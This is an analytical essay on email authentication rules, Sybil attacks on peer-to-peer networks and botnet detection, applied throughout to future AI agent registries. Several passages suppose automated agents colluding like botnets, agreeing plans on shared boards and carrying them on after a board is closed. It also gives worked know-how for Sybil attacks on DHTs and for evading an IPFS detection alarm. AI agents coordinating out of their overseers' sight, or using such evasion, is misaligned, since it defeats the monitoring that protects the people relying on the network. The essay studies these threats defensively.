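Google introduced stricter rules for bulk senders in February 2024, and Yahoo introduced similar ones. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy, and use a From address whose domain matches the one authenticated by SPF or DKIM. Mailing lists and forwarders are exempt from the matching requirement. Google started with temporary errors on a small share of failing mail and planned to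 begin rejecting it gradually from April 2024, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. Google tightened enforcement again in November 2025.

Senders responded quickly to the rules. Valimail, which sells authentication services, reports in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* that 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. It also cites Google's own figures for the effect of the rules, which show that Gmail users were sent 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice.

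If those 265 billion messages are the 65%, the remainder is still large:

unauthenticated messages without the drop = 265 billion / 0.65 ≈ 408 billion

unauthenticated messages remaining = 408 billion − 265 billion ≈ 143 billion a year, or about 390 million a day

These figures are good evidence that the rules increased the use of authentication, but only weak evidence that less forged mail gets through. The count falls whether a legitimate company adds a signature or a forger gives up, and some of the remaining messages are legitimate mail from badly configured servers. Google also accepts a policy of "p=none", so a domain can meet the rule without asking anyone to block forgeries.

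Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with a rule for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer accounts. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* says that both SPF and DKIM must pass and that the domain must have a DMARC record. Microsoft has given different accounts of the penalty. Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes Microsoft as saying it decided to reject failing messages so that nobody would wonder why they were in the junk folder. But Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes the junk folder as the first step and rejection as a possible second. The rule's effect is hard to separate from that of Google's rule, since many bulk senders already had to authenticate their mail for Gmail.

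Agent networks could end up in the same deadlock. The A2A protocol makes signatures optional on agent cards, the files where agents publish their names and skills. An agent that refused all unsigned cards would lose potential partners, and an agent that signed its card would gain little as long as other agents accepted unsigned ones.

### What a pass doesn't show

A DMARC pass means only that the owner of a domain authorised the use of its name. Herr and Levine stress that it doesn't mean the message is safe or wanted. Mallory can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for his own domain and send spam that passes every check. Filters can then use the domain's history of sending spam to judge its later mail, but he can cheaply replace the domain.

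DMARC does not stop Mallory from registering a domain that looks like the hotel's. Malwarebytes' *Email spoofing* gives the example of ma1warebytes.org, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. Fraudsters use such domains to pose as company executives, and they receive any replies. DMARC also does not stop Mallory from using an unrelated address with the display name "Hotel Bookings". Many mail programs show the display name more prominently than the address.

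Software that compares names character by character won't confuse a 1 with an l. An agent that has already stored the hotel's domain is therefore safer from lookalikes than a person, as long as ordinary software, not the model, makes the comparison. But at first contact the agent has no stored domain to compare against, so it depends on the search engine, registry or message that supplied the name.

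The checks also verify only the domain. A pass for gmail.com shows that Google authorised the message, and Bob has to rely on Google to prevent one user from writing as another. A company that hosts thousands of agents under one domain would have the same responsibility.

Giving each customer a subdomain could make matters worse. Herr and Levine describe how an attacker who controls the DNS records of evil.example.com can send mail that passes as example.com under DMARC's default matching rule. The owner of example.com can prevent this by requiring an exact match, or by not letting customers control the DNS records of their subdomains.

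### Domain names as a root of trust

SPF, DKIM and DMARC all rely on DNS as their root of trust. Anyone who gains control of the hotel's DNS records can add their own server to its SPF list, publish a new DKIM key and send mail that passes as the hotel's. An attacker who can forge DNS replies can also make false mail look genuine, unless the domain's owner signs its DNS records and receivers check the signatures.

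Domains also change hands, as freenode.net did. If the hotel forgets to renew example.com, whoever registers it next can pass every check and benefit from the hotel's good reputation. An agent could remember the hotel's key and warn its principal when the key changes, but honest owners replace their keys too, so some warnings would be false alarms.

This dependence on DNS also kept email fairly open. Herr and Levine explain that DMARC's designers wanted to avoid third parties and prior agreements between senders and receivers. Anyone who can register a domain can publish the necessary records. Domain owners can also move to another mail provider and keep their addresses, whereas someone with a gmail.com address must give it up when they leave Google. Agents could also change providers and keep their names if their principals owned the domains used in those names.

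### The cost to small mail servers

The response to Google's rules shows how much senders depend on a few providers. Google could change the practice of millions of domains without changing the email protocol. The large providers also help write the standards. The DKIM2 draft has three authors, who work for Yahoo, Google and a smaller provider, Fastmail.

Suppose Alice wants to run a mail server for a local club. She needs a domain, SPF or DKIM, and a reverse DNS record, which links her server's IP address back to its name. Usually only the company that supplies the address can set that record, so she has to ask for it. If the club ever sends a newsletter to 5,000 Gmail users in one day, Google will permanently treat it as a bulk sender. She will then need both SPF and DKIM, a DMARC policy and encrypted connections, and should keep spam complaints below 0.1% of messages. Google expects to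 also require the From line to match both the domain authenticated by SPF and the one authenticated by DKIM.

Even a correct setup doesn't guarantee delivery. On its support site for senders, Microsoft warned that a problem could make it reject mail from certain IP addresses at higher rates, and asked affected senders to keep submitting tickets. In a 2025 comment under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, a customer complained that Outlook was blocking business-critical mail even though SPF, DKIM and DMARC all passed. Another user suggested that the domains might not match. The complaint shows how hard such failures can be to diagnose from outside, though not how common they are. Google lets bulk senders who meet every requirement escalate a delivery problem, but its FAQ mentions no such route for small servers.

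The providers reply that their users are better protected. Kumaran argues that attackers hide among badly configured bulk senders, and that everyone who uses email benefits when those senders adopt open standards. He quotes Marcel Becker of Yahoo, who says that all users deserve this safety whoever their provider is. The strictest rules also do not apply to anyone who sends fewer than 5,000 messages a day.

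This is a good defence of the authentication requirements, since Alice can publish the records once, at little cost and without Google's permission. It is a weaker defence of private judgements about her server's reputation, which she can't inspect and may have no way to appeal. But receivers can't rely on authentication alone, because spammers authenticate their own domains too. If most agents came to depend on a few large platforms, those platforms could make signatures on agent cards nearly universal within months. They could also ignore an honest agent with a valid signature, and its principal might never learn why.

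## Peer-to-peer networks: one attacker with many identities

SPF, DKIM and DMARC prevent Mallory from writing in the hotel's name, but he can still register a thousand domains and authenticate his mail from each one. Peer-to-peer networks are especially exposed to this kind of attacker because they rely on having many participants for safety. For instance, a network might store twenty copies of a record on different computers so that the record survives if a few computers fail or their owners cheat, but this only works if the computers belong to different people.

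### Why strangers can't prove that they are different people

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* considers a computer whose only information about other participants comes from their messages. Honest participants present one identity each, and dishonest ones present as many as they can. The other assumptions favour the defender. Every message arrives within a limited time, nobody can jam the network, and cryptography works, so each participant can use a public key as a name that nobody else can forge. A defence that fails under these conditions will also fail on the real internet.

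Without a central authority, the computer can either test newcomers itself or accept those whom existing members vouch for.

A test has to demand something that one party can't do twice at once. Douceur suggests replying within a short time, storing a large amount of unique data, or solving a puzzle like Hashcash's. One problem is that the test must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with ρ times that machine's resources can pass as ρ participants. If the weakest machine is a phone and Mallory has a server a thousand times as fast, he can have a thousand identities.

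Timing is a worse problem. Unless the computer tests everyone at the same moment, Mallory can use one server to pass the test under any number of names, one after another. Storage tests are a partial exception because the computer can keep checking that each identity still has its data. But this works only if the data fills most of every honest participant's disk.

Vouching fails too. Suppose a network accepts any newcomer vouched for by *q* members. Once Mallory has *q* identities in the network, they can vouch for as many others as he likes. If members test newcomers at different times, he can get many identities accepted even with the resources of a single weak machine, by showing one identity to the first *q* members, another to the next *q*, and so on. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, this gives him 1,000 / 10 = 100 accepted identities.

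Douceur concludes that a network without an authority can prevent Sybil attacks only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every identity at the same time, and each identity must be vouched for by more participants than there are dishonest ones. He proves that the tests fail without such conditions. His claim that large networks can't meet them is a practical judgement, but a convincing one, especially for agents, which may run on anything from a phone to a data centre. His argument doesn't rule out tests that increase the resources a Sybil attack requires.

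Some networks implicitly depend on an authority. A network that identifies participants by IP address, for example, relies on the organisations that hand out addresses. Douceur warns that a change made outside the network can undermine this way of identifying participants. He gives the example of a proposal to let computers vary their addresses for privacy under IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system.

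### Surrounding one key in a distributed hash table

A distributed hash table (DHT) is a lookup table spread across many computers, called nodes. Each node has a long number as its identifier, and each record has a key in the same range of numbers, often a hash of the record's name or content. The table stores each record on the nodes whose identifiers are closest to its key.

Most of the large DHTs use a design called Kademlia. It measures distance by comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ. The distance between 1011 and 0111 is therefore 1100, or 12 in decimal. Numbers that share their first bits are close together. Suppose agents used such a table as their registry, and Bob's agent wanted the hotel's address:

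1. Bob's agent hashes the hotel's name to get the key, and asks the nodes it knows that are closest to the key.
2. Each of them replies with the closest nodes that it knows.
3. Bob's agent asks those nodes in turn, and continues until it finds none closer.
4. It gets the record from the closest nodes, typically a group of twenty.

Mallory can hide the hotel by running twenty nodes that are closer to the key than any honest node. The hotel will then store its record only on his nodes, which will reply to Bob's agent that the record doesn't exist. *A Sybil-Proof Distributed Hash Table* (Lesniewski-Laas and Kaashoek, 2010) calls this a clustering attack, as opposed to a brute-force attack on the whole table.

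To stop nodes from choosing their own positions, many networks compute the identifier by hashing the node's public key. But Mallory can keep generating keys until enough of the hashes fall where he wants them. With a million honest nodes and 256-bit identifiers, the calculation is:

average distance from the key to the closest honest node = 2²⁵⁶ / 1,000,001

chance that a random identifier falls within that distance ≈ 1 / 1,000,000

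attempts needed for 20 identifiers ≈ 20 × 1,000,000 = 20 million

If the closest honest node is at half the average distance, Mallory needs 40 million attempts. *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT* (de Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat, 2025) reports that generating a key pair took about 1.35 microseconds on the computer used. At that speed, 20 million attempts take 27 seconds and 40 million take 54. For about one key in ten, the closest honest node is so near that he needs more than 190 million attempts, but 190 million still take only about four minutes. The number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of honest nodes, so with a billion of them the average case would still take less than eight hours.

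If the hotel signs its record and Bob's agent already knows the hotel's key, Mallory can't substitute a false record. But Mallory can still hide the real one, and the signature won't help Bob's agent find it.

### Attacks on file-sharing networks

Kad, the DHT used by the file-sharing program eMule, let nodes choose their own identifiers. It had between 3 and 4.3 million nodes online when Steiner, Biersack and En-Najjary studied it in 2007 for *Exploiting KAD*. They ran 65,536 Sybils on a single machine, all within one 256th of the identifier range, and sent greetings to the real nodes there so that those nodes would add the Sybils to their contact lists. In one day, the Sybils recorded 1.4 million different files shared by 1.5 million users.

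Hiding content took far fewer Sybils, since eight placed around a keyword were enough to capture every search for it. The Sybils could also answer searches with a victim's address, which made the searchers flood the victim with traffic. When the researchers tried this on their own machines, it produced several megabits of traffic a second. False entries in an agent registry could likewise send thousands of honest agents to an uninvolved server.

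Kad's developers later added a limit on nodes per IP address, a check on identities and protection against floods. According to *Evaluation of Sybil Attacks Protection Schemes in KAD*, these defenses stopped the earlier attacks, but an attacker with modest resources could still control a small part of the network by distributing the attack.

In *Real-World Sybil Attacks in BitTorrent Mainline DHT*, Wang and Kangasharju looked for Sybils that other people were already running. They asked BitTorrent's network for random identifiers that almost certainly belonged to no node. An honest node replies with its closest contacts, but an attacker who wants to capture traffic claims to have the requested identifier. The researchers also searched for made-up files. Honest nodes only reply to such a search, so any node that later asked the researchers for one of those files was suspicious.

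BitTorrent's network contained an estimated 300,000 Sybils in 2011. More than half belonged to one operator using a few servers rented from Amazon. The operator could run so many because BitTorrent's protocol did not require a node to verify that a reply came from the identity it had contacted. The servers could therefore answer each check with a random identity, without keeping track of which ones they had used. They also logged the requests they received. Another 27% of the Sybils belonged to a large internet provider, which seemed to be steering its customers towards each other's copies of files, probably to keep the traffic inside its own network.

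The researchers saw no sign of malice, although both operators could monitor much of what people shared or downloaded. They proposed that nodes check the identity in each reply and include a challenge in each query. This would force an attacker to keep track of all its identities, but it wouldn't stop an attacker with enough memory and computing power.

An attacker needed only passive Sybils to defeat Vanish, a 2009 system for self-destructing messages. Vanish encrypted a message, split the key into ten shares and stored them in the DHT of Vuze, another file-sharing program, whose DHT had about a million nodes. Any seven shares could restore the key. Vuze deleted stored data after eight hours, which was supposed to make the message permanently unreadable.

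But Vuze nodes copied their data to new neighbours, so an attacker could collect the shares by joining in many places. Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues describe one version of this attack in *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs*. It ran 50 nodes on each of ten small rented servers and gave every node a new identity every 150 seconds, for a total of 96,000 identities in eight hours. Vuze derived identifiers from a node's IP address and port number, so the attacker could get a new one by changing the port. This is an example of Douceur's timing problem, because the same servers supported one set of identities after another.

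The attacker didn't need every share either. If he records each share with probability *p*, his chance of getting at least seven of the ten is:

P = Σ C(10, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 10

This gives 17% when *p* is 50%, 88% when it is 80%, and 99% when it is 90%. Vanish's designers assumed the attacker's success would grow linearly, and estimated that an attack would cost $860,000 a year. Wolchok and colleagues' most efficient attack could recover 99% of messages for $5,900 a year.

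A DHT for agents would have the same privacy problem. Someone with enough nodes could log which suppliers a company's agents look up, and perhaps infer the company's plans.

### Hiding files on IPFS

The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) stores files under a hash of their contents, and its DHT records who has a copy. In *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System*, Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues (2023) estimated that the network had about 25,000 nodes. They tested a clustering attack on the live network, using random files they had published themselves. Making 99% of lookups fail took 45 Sybils rather than twenty, because nodes don't always agree on which twenty are closest. The attack cost about $4. If honest nodes already had the record, the attacker had to wait up to 48 hours for it to expire.

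To detect the attack, a node counts how many leading bits each of the twenty closest nodes shares with the key. It then compares the observed proportions, *q*(*x*), with those expected from random identifiers, *p*(*x*):

D = Σ *q*(*x*) × ln(*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*))

Suppose ten of the twenty nodes should share 9 bits with the key, five should share 10, and five should share 11 or more. If Mallory's Sybils take all twenty places and all share 11 or more, D = 1 × ln(1 / 0.25) = 1.39. This is above the alarm threshold of 0.94, so the node sends its record to every node in the region around the key that should contain twenty honest nodes. Mallory can add Sybils to the region, but he can't remove the honest nodes. In tests, this method detected about 99% of attacks, with false alarms about 4% of the time.

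De Moura Netto and colleagues evaded the alarm by imitating the expected pattern. In the example, Mallory could place 14 Sybils so that, together with six honest nodes, they still make groups of ten, five and five, which makes D zero. On the real network, the researchers could usually take about 14 of the twenty places without setting off the alarm. To counter the remaining honest nodes, each Sybil answered lookups with ten made-up providers of the file, because IPFS stops searching once it has found ten. Nearly half of lookups failed after two days, and about 80% failed from the tenth day on.

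Unlike the other research group, De Moura Netto and colleagues recommend sending every record to the whole region whether or not anything looks suspicious. They also recommend having lookups follow several separate paths, and report that the combination stops both attacks. The publisher has to send extra copies to any Sybils in the region, but an attacker can no longer avoid the defence by looking normal. IPFS had not adopted the earlier defence when De Moura Netto and colleagues wrote their paper.

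### How a botnet swamped I2P

On 3 February 2026, users of I2P, an anonymity network that passes messages through volunteers' computers, began reporting that they couldn't connect. The operators of Kimwolf, a botnet of hijacked TV boxes, digital picture frames and routers, said on Discord that they had disrupted the network by accident. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), they had tried to add 700,000 bots to it. I2P's founder says the network has 15,000 to 20,000 devices on a typical day, so there would have been at least 35 bots for every ordinary device.

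It isn't clear how many new routers joined the network. *Users Reporting Network Under Attack* (Chef K, 2026) quotes a developers' chat that mentions 15,000, and users reported tens of thousands. The new routers couldn't relay data, and honest users had trouble finding ones that could. A week later, the network was still at about half its normal capacity.

The bots were real devices in people's homes, so they would have passed even a perfect test for separate machines. Agent networks face the same risk from someone who hijacks other people's agents instead of creating new ones.

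In 2024, I2P found that attackers could exploit Sybil detection. According to I2P's *Releases* page, version 2.5.1 disabled the parts of its detection tool that relied on IP addresses, because attackers were using them to strengthen and prolong an attack.

### Certificates and limits on addresses

The simplest answer to Douceur's argument is to have an authority issue the identifiers. Steiner and colleagues describe a proposal by Castro and others in which trusted authorities sign each node's identifier and either charge for it or tie it to an IP address. This would stop Mallory from generating millions of identifiers to find one near the hotel's key.

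Steiner and colleagues sketched a version for Kad that relies on phone numbers. A user sends the authority a mobile number, an IP address and an expiry date. The authority creates the node's identifier by encrypting the address and date with its private key, then texts the identifier to the phone. Other nodes can use the authority's public key to check that the identifier matches the address. The authority gives each phone number and address only one identifier at a time.

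This design has not been tested, and it has obvious drawbacks. Users would need a new identifier whenever their internet provider changed their IP address. The authority would learn everyone's phone number, and nobody could join while it was offline. If the authority used blind signatures, which would let it sign a text without seeing it, it could limit the number of certificates without knowing which node used which. But withdrawing a certificate from someone who abused it would then be harder.

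A network can limit contacts by IP address without a new authority. An IPFS node, for example, keeps at most three contacts from any block of 65,536 addresses, but it doesn't apply this limit to the nodes it meets during a lookup. Sridhar and colleagues argue that such limits, like proof of work, make an attack that needs about 45 identities only slightly harder. Even if IPFS applied the limit everywhere, an attacker would need addresses in just 15 blocks.

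Addresses are also easy to rent. In July 2026, KrebsOnSecurity reported that the FBI had seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a service that routes customers' traffic through household internet connections. Security firms had linked NetNut to a botnet of at least two million devices. A strict limit per address would also shut out honest people who share one, as email blocklists do.

### Vouching through friends

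SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), both by Haifeng Yu and colleagues, use a social network to limit how many Sybils a participant accepts. Mallory can create any number of accounts and link them to each other, but he has to persuade a real person for each link to an honest account. The designers assumed that he would have few such links, so his accounts would form a cluster largely separate from the rest of the network.

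In SybilGuard, each account traces a long route from friend to friend. Alice accepts Bob if his route crosses hers, which is very likely if both are honest. Each account forwards routes by a fixed rule, so routes that arrive over the same link also leave over the same link. Routes from Mallory's thousands of accounts therefore merge as they cross his few bridges, which limits how many different accounts Alice will accept. In simulations with a million accounts, SybilGuard accepted about 2,000 Sybils for each bridge. SybilLimit accepted about ten, so if Mallory fooled 50 people, it would accept about 500 of his accounts.

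Data from Renren, a Chinese social network, contradicted the assumption that fake accounts cluster together. In 2011, Zhi Yang and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 fake accounts they had detected there and another 560,000 that the company had caught. Few were linked to other fakes. Most had befriended ordinary users, many of whom would accept requests from strangers, so there was no cluster for SybilGuard to isolate.

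This doesn't refute the mathematics, since SybilGuard was meant for relationships of real trust, not casual online friendships. But it makes the method hard to use, because large social networks record casual friendships. Wang and Kangasharju also point out that many peer-to-peer systems have no suitable social network. Newcomers without friends in the system can't get in, and the links reveal who knows whom.

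*Persea* instead lets a node join only if an existing node invites it, and the new node's identifier depends on its place in the tree of invitations. Mallory then needs an invitation to a position near the hotel's key before he can surround the key with his own nodes. The drawback is that people can no longer join without permission.

Agents don't have friends in this sense, and an agent could send convincing requests to thousands of others in an hour. Links would have to represent something that takes money or effort to establish, such as a contract or a history of payments between principals. The hotel and the railway could vouch for each other on that basis, but a new hotel would struggle to find its first partner.

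### Bitcoin: counting computation

Bitcoin avoids the problem by not counting participants. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of payments to a shared record by solving a puzzle like Hashcash's. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its share of all the computation. If Mallory divides one machine's work among a thousand identities, each has a thousandth of the machine's chance, so his total chance stays the same.

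Timing isn't a problem here either, because the contest never stops and Mallory can't use the same computation twice. Resources are still unequal, but Bitcoin accepts that and gives more influence to miners with more computing power. Someone who wants to reverse a payment has to produce a longer version of the record than everyone else. If they control a share *s* of the computation, less than half, and are *z* blocks behind, the chance that they ever catch up is:

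(*s* / (1 − *s*))ᶻ

A miner who has 10% of the computing power and is six blocks behind has about one chance in 530,000 of catching up. With 40%, the chance is 8.8%, and a miner with more than half will eventually catch up.

Identities still matter in Bitcoin because nodes learn about new blocks from other nodes. *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Heilman, Kendler and colleagues, 2015) showed how an attacker with enough IP addresses could take over all of a node's connections. A node opens eight connections itself and accepts up to 116 from others (Heilman, 2019, *Bitcoin network partitioning & network-level privacy attacks*). The attacker fills the node's list of known addresses with his own and waits for the node to restart. The node then picks its eight outgoing connections from that list, and the attacker also takes up the incoming ones.

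A shop in this position could hand over goods after seeing a payment that the rest of the network never accepts. The attack can also change the contest between miners. Suppose Mallory has 40% of the computation and cuts off honest miners who have 30%. Mallory then has more computation than the remaining honest miners, who have the other 30%, without buying any more machines. Heilman and colleagues proposed countermeasures, partly inspired by the design of botnets, to make the attack harder while keeping the network open.

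Influence over Bitcoin has also become concentrated because miners want regular income. The network adds about 144 blocks a day, so a miner with a millionth of the computing power wins a block once every 19 years on average. Miners therefore join pools, which share the rewards and pay out regularly. According to b10c, in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, six pools mined 96% to 99% of blocks. Foundry and AntPool together controlled 60% to 70% of the computing power, including smaller pools associated with AntPool.

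Figures from 2026 count AntPool by itself. Hashrate Index's *Top Bitcoin Mining Pools* gives Foundry 26.6%, AntPool 21.0% and F2Pool 16.4%, or 64% in total. D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* puts the three largest pools at 58% of the blocks mined over a month. Pools don't own all of this computing power, and miners can leave a pool that misbehaves. Until they do, the pool normally decides which payments go into its blocks.

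Anyone can still join Bitcoin without permission or a real name, but people without specialised machines and cheap electricity have almost no say in which payments go into the record. Giving more influence to those with more computing power would work poorly for an agent registry that rates hotels, because owning more computers doesn't make anyone a better judge of a hotel.

### Tor: a few authorities keep the list

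Tor hides where internet traffic comes from by passing it through several volunteers' computers, called relays. To handle Sybils, it relies on a small central group of about nine servers, called directory authorities. They vote every hour on a list of relays, and users' programs accept the list if a majority of the authorities sign it. The authorities' keys come with the software and are its root of trust. The authorities can expel relays and limit how many share an IP address. Users' programs also prefer fast relays, so even many slow ones carry little traffic.

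Two attacks in 2014 show the strengths and limits of this system. In December, a group started about 3,000 relays on rented cloud servers. The relays had less than 1% of the network's capacity, and the authorities soon removed them. A smaller attack earlier that year did more harm. About 115 fast relays joined at the end of January and provided 6.4% of the capacity for the first step of users' connections. They altered traffic in a way that could help identify people using Tor's hidden services. Relays can be expelled only after somebody notices an attack, so Tor did not remove these until 4 July, five months later.

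Anyone can still offer a relay without giving a real name, and Tor's users remain anonymous. But the authorities can exclude an honest relay, and someone who took over a majority of the authorities could give everyone a false list of relays. Agent registries could copy this by having several independent organisations vote on entries. Agents would then depend on the people who chose those organisations, as Tor's users depend on the people who chose the authorities.

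### What is scarce for someone who runs agents?

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers, found no general solution, and reported that most proposals test resources. For agents, how useful such a test is depends on whether running ten thousand identities takes much more of the tested resource than running one.

Requiring agents to solve reasoning problems is a poor way to limit fake identities. Suppose a registry gave every agent a daily problem that took 1,000 tokens to solve. At 40 cents per million tokens, ten thousand fake agents would cost Mallory $4 a day. He could also solve the problems one after another on the same machine, unless the registry set them all at the same moment with a short deadline.

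A waiting period isn't much better. If the registry trusted only agents that had been registered for a year, Mallory could register ten thousand today and they would all qualify a year from now. He would have to plan ahead, but he would wait no longer for ten thousand agents than for one.

Blockchain accounts are often cheap to create. An ordinary account on the Ethereum blockchain is a pair of keys, which costs nothing to make. Programmable accounts are more useful to agents, but creating them costs money. *Toward Web 4.0* cites measurements that creating one takes 381,489 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, or about 18 times as much as a simple transfer. If gas cost a billionth of an ether per unit, ten thousand accounts would cost 3.8 ether, or about $11,400 at $3,000 per ether. Mallory would pay this only once and could use the accounts for years.

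Unlike these tests, the refundable deposit that could deter spammers doesn't require the registry to check everyone at once, because Mallory can't use the same money for two identities while both deposits are locked. If each node on IPFS had to lock up $100, the 45 Sybils that hide a file would tie up $4,500, whereas the attack cost $4. But a rich attacker could still afford the deposits, and requiring them would exclude some honest volunteers.

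Legal identity is harder to multiply, because a passport belongs to one person. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* proposes linking each agent's code to a responsible user and a blockchain identity, in a network built on libp2p, the library IPFS uses. Others could then trace misconduct to a user, but this would limit Sybils only if users couldn't easily obtain more identities. Criminals can buy stolen documents or pay other people to register on their behalf. Honest users would also lose some anonymity.

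How much protection a network needs also depends on what it uses identities for. When Bob's agent looks up a signed record and already knows the hotel's key, it needs only one honest node, because it can recognise the right answer among any number of false ones. It can't check opinions about the hotel's cleanliness this way, and if Mallory invents enough reviewers, they can outvote the real guests. A registry that publishes ratings therefore has much more reason to demand deposits or proof of identity than one that only publishes addresses.

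## Botnets: machines coordinating over networks built for others

A deposit or an identity check can stop Mallory from inventing ten thousand participants, but Mallory can still direct ten thousand real ones. Criminals did this with botnets, which are the closest historical case of collusion among automated participants. Each hijacked computer connected correctly and gave the right password if a channel required one, so defenders could not identify it when it joined. They had to compare the behavior of many machines or find where the machines got their orders.

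### Why botnets gathered on IRC

Channel operators wrote the first IRC bots to help run busy channels. *The Zombie Roundup*, by Cooke, Jahanian and McPherson, dates one of the earliest, Eggdrop, to 1993. Later bots attacked other users and servers by flooding them with traffic. Attacking bigger targets required more machines, and because few people would lend their computers for this, attackers hijacked them.

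An attacker who contacted each machine directly would have risked revealing their own location. IRC already had public channels, delivered messages almost instantly, and rarely checked who anyone was. The bots joined a channel and waited, and the attacker could reach them all with one message.

This also helped defenders. Every bot had to know where to meet, so investigators could use a captured copy of the program to find the channel. They could then often read the orders, count the members and ask the server's operator to close the channel. Anyone who hosts a message board for agents has the same advantage, as long as the agents write in a form that people can read.

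Botnets were getting smaller by 2005. Network operators told Cooke and colleagues that they had once seen botnets of 80,000 to 140,000 machines, but now commonly saw a few hundred to a few thousand. Pressure from defenders may have been one reason, since small botnets were harder to detect. But small botnets were also easier to sell, and faster home connections meant an attack needed fewer machines.

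### Inside 192 botnets

In *A Multifaceted Approach to Understanding the Botnet Phenomenon* (2006), Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues tracked 192 IRC botnets over more than three months. They collected the malicious programs with decoy computers, ran each one in isolation to learn which channel it joined, and sent a harmless imitation of the bot there. They also checked about 800,000 DNS servers and found signs on about 11% of them that someone had recently looked up a botnet's server.

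The measured size of a botnet depended on how the researchers counted its machines. In three botnets whose servers announced arrivals and departures, an average of more than 10,000 machines had joined over time, but at most about 3,000 were online at once. Across the botnets they tracked, bots stayed in a channel for about 25 minutes on average. Similarly, the number of agents that have ever visited a board could be much larger than the number that can act together at once.

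At the end of the study, 84% of the botnets' IRC servers were still running, and those that had shut down had lasted 47 days on average. One server was offline from 12 to 30 April 2006. Soon after it returned, its botnet was growing quickly again and had reinfected the researchers' decoys. In another case, the researchers were watching two botnets when the bots in one received an order to move, and membership of the other immediately surged.

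Losing the channel didn't always stop the machines either. Of the 192 programs, 34 searched for new victims without waiting for orders. Infected machines kept spreading these programs even though each program's channel or server was unreachable, in some cases because a public IRC network had banned the channel. Agents might also continue with a plan after losing the board where they agreed on it, so whoever closes the board would also need to stop the agents' current tasks.

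### Detection by correlation

Cooke and colleagues looked for a feature that would identify a bot's connection by itself, and found none. Some connections lasted more than nine hours and others less than a second. Gu, Zhang and Lee, in *BotSniffer*, compared clients with each other instead. Bots that receive the same order tend to respond alike and at about the same time, which people rarely do. BotSniffer's test for chat messages works roughly as follows:

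1. It groups the clients that connect to the same server.
2. It collects the messages that the group sends within a short period.
3. It compares every pair of messages. If more than half of the pairs are similar, it counts the round as evidence of a botnet.
4. It repeats this until the evidence is strong enough to raise an alarm or clear the group.

A separate test checks whether a large share of the group starts scanning other computers or sending spam in the same period. The test works even if the bots encrypt their messages.

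To compare two messages, BotSniffer splits each into overlapping pairs of characters:

similarity = 2 × pairs in common / total pairs in both messages

"Task done" and "task gone" each have eight pairs of adjacent characters, counting the space as a character, and they share six. Their similarity is 2 × 6 / 16 = 0.75. Neither message looks suspicious by itself, but it would be odd for fifty strangers to send one or the other within the same minute.

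One such coincidence proves little, so BotSniffer adds up the evidence over several rounds. Suppose a round of similar messages has a probability of 80% if the clients are bots. For two unrelated people, Gu and colleagues use a probability of 15%. Each round then multiplies the odds in favour of a botnet:

similar messages: 0.80 / 0.15 ≈ 5.3

different messages: 0.20 / 0.85 ≈ 0.24

Gu and colleagues aimed to miss at most 1% of botnets and to raise a false alarm for at most 0.5% of innocent servers, so the alarm sounds when the combined factor reaches 0.99 / 0.005 = 198. Three similar rounds in a row bring the factor to about 152, and a fourth brings it to about 809, which triggers the alarm.

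BotSniffer detected all eight botnets, though the researchers had produced five of the recordings in their own laboratory. They measured false alarms on 189 days of their university's IRC traffic, which they presumed was free of botnets. BotSniffer wrongly flagged 11 of 6,848 servers, or 0.16%. All 11 errors came from a fallback method used when only one client is visible, and none came from the group comparison. One occurred because several people in a channel were typing rows of @ signs at the same time.

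Eight botnets are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. A false-alarm rate of 0.16% would flag 1,600 innocent servers in a million. Bots can avoid detection by waiting a long time before they respond, but Gu and colleagues point out that the operator then can't count on the bots to act promptly.

This defence lets anyone join and speak without giving a name, but someone has to watch many clients at once. Gu and colleagues suggest placing sensors in many networks and sending their data to a central repository. Whoever ran such a repository for agents could learn which companies' agents deal with each other.

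### Storm: counting and disrupting a peer-to-peer botnet

BotSniffer was designed for botnets with a central server. Storm, the botnet whose spam sales Kanich and colleagues measured, had no central channel for defenders to close. Its bots found their instructions through Overnet, a distributed hash table that ordinary people used for file sharing.

In *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*, Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008) began by running a captured copy of Storm on an isolated machine. They restarted it repeatedly to learn which keys it looked up, and set the machine's clock forward to learn future keys. They also wrote a crawler, a program that queries each node for its contacts, then queries those contacts for theirs. It could list every node in the network within 20 to 40 seconds.

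The crawler found 45,000 to 80,000 participants online at once between October 2007 and early February 2008, but it couldn't tell which were bots. To find out, the researchers introduced about 16.8 million Sybil identities, all run from one computer, and recorded the requests that reached them. Between 5,000 and 6,000 participants a day published entries typical of Storm. Not every bot published such entries, so the number of bots lay between this count and the total number of participants. Some of the participants were Sybils from other research groups studying the same botnet.

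In October 2007, newer versions of Storm began moving to an encrypted network of their own. This made the bots easier to count, because no ordinary users shared the network. Researchers found between 5,000 and 40,000 bots online at once.

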